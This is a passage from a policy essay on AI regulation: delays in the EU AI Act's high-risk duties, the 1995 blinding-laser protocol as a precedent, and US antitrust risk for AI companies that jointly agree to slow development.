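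All these laws were slow compared with the release of new models. In the 37 months between the first guide and the British Act, Stability AI released the image models SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and its former employees released FLUX.1. Text models change even faster. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 with the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro in about three months, and the European process took nearly three times as long.

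That comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because a law about purpose does not become obsolete when somebody releases a new model. Britain's offence, for example, covers programs that nobody has written yet. A threshold based on computing power would become outdated much faster. The main harm from delay is that people suffer in the meantime and offenders collect tools that nobody can recover by passing a law later.

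### Duties that Europe postponed

The regulation that banned nudification systems also postponed the AI Act's main duties on high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and border control were due to comply in August 2026 and now have until 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. These delays of 16 and 12 months are both longer than the nine months between the new ban's proposal and its application.

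This contrast fits the pessimists' argument. Hardly any respectable company would defend a nudification app, but many sell or use software that sorts job applicants. Another, more innocent explanation is that technical standards were late. Companies can obey a ban by stopping, but they need standards that explain how to comply with the duties on high-risk systems. The Commission had wanted to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards. According to Cuatrecasas, the Parliament and the Council rejected that and insisted on fixed dates.

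Another provision lets a practice settle before the rules take effect. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A company with a doubtful product therefore has good reason to sell it early and to avoid improving it later, although many AI products change too often for the exemption to last.

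### Blinding lasers

States have occasionally banned a weapon before armies adopted it widely. On 13 October 1995, a conference in Vienna added a protocol on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which diplomats later discussed autonomous weapons. The protocol forbids the use or transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind people who are looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses. It took effect in July 1998 and has more than 100 parties, including the United States, Russia and China.

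Laser weapons already existed by then. A Chinese state company had displayed a portable laser, the ZM-87, at an arms fair in early 1995, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted system. Sweden had raised the issue of blinding lasers in the 1980s, and the International Committee of the Red Cross held meetings of doctors, lawyers and weapons experts from 1989 to 1991. Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes in 1995. That September the Pentagon gave up lasers designed to blind people permanently, and in October it cancelled the army's system.

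Several things made the ban possible. Everyone could understand permanent blindness before a war demonstrated it, so the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on, did not apply. Armies had other ways to disable an enemy and lost little by giving these weapons up. No large industry had yet grown around them.

The drafters also kept the ban narrow. Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and these lasers can damage eyes too. The protocol does not ban them, even if they blind someone incidentally, but it requires states to take precautions against blinding. An attempt to ban all military lasers would almost certainly have failed.

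The protocol on blinding lasers does not forbid developing or making them, and it has no inspectors, so a state could stockpile them without breaking it. The ban may have survived mainly because armies had little interest in the weapons, which makes it a poor guide to whether a ban would hold for AI that armies want.

A rule against hidden loyalties could satisfy many of the same conditions. The harm is easy to explain, no lawful industry depends on hidden loyalties, and a narrow definition could exempt limits that developers openly build into their models. But a hidden loyalty in exported software could be worth far more to a government than a blinding laser, and is much harder to detect. An importing country could start without other countries' agreement by requiring disclosure and inspection in its own purchases.

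### Competition law and agreed restraint

Companies could escape the race by agreeing to slow down together, but in the United States such an agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and people who lose money because of such an agreement can sue for three times their loss. If the leading AI companies agreed not to release stronger models for a year, customers might well argue that the agreement had denied them a better product.

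On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat the company leaders' public support for a slowdown as evidence of the agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

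The subscribers may find it hard to prove their case from speeches alone. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without facts suggesting an agreement. American courts also generally protect companies that jointly lobby Congress for a law that would slow all of them, even when their aim is to reduce competition.

Amodei's worry still has a basis in the case law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended an ethics rule that banned competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and said the engineers should take that argument to Congress. A court could respond the same way to AI companies that agreed to pause for safety.

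Competition authorities have good reason to distrust such agreements. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on technology to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. AI companies with a broad exemption could similarly agree on the least safety testing each would do and call it a common standard.

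Most cooperation against malicious AI should carry a much smaller legal risk than a joint pause. Since 2023, technology companies including Google and Meta have used a programme called Lantern to share warning signs about accounts involved in child abuse. Sharing similar warnings about people who sell criminal chatbots would not raise the price of legitimate ones. Companies would need to be more careful with a shared blacklist, since they could use it to exclude a rival or a harmless researcher.

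For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators issued such guidance for computer security in 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The agencies could issue a similar statement on AI without waiting for Congress, though it would not bind the courts or stop private plaintiffs from suing.
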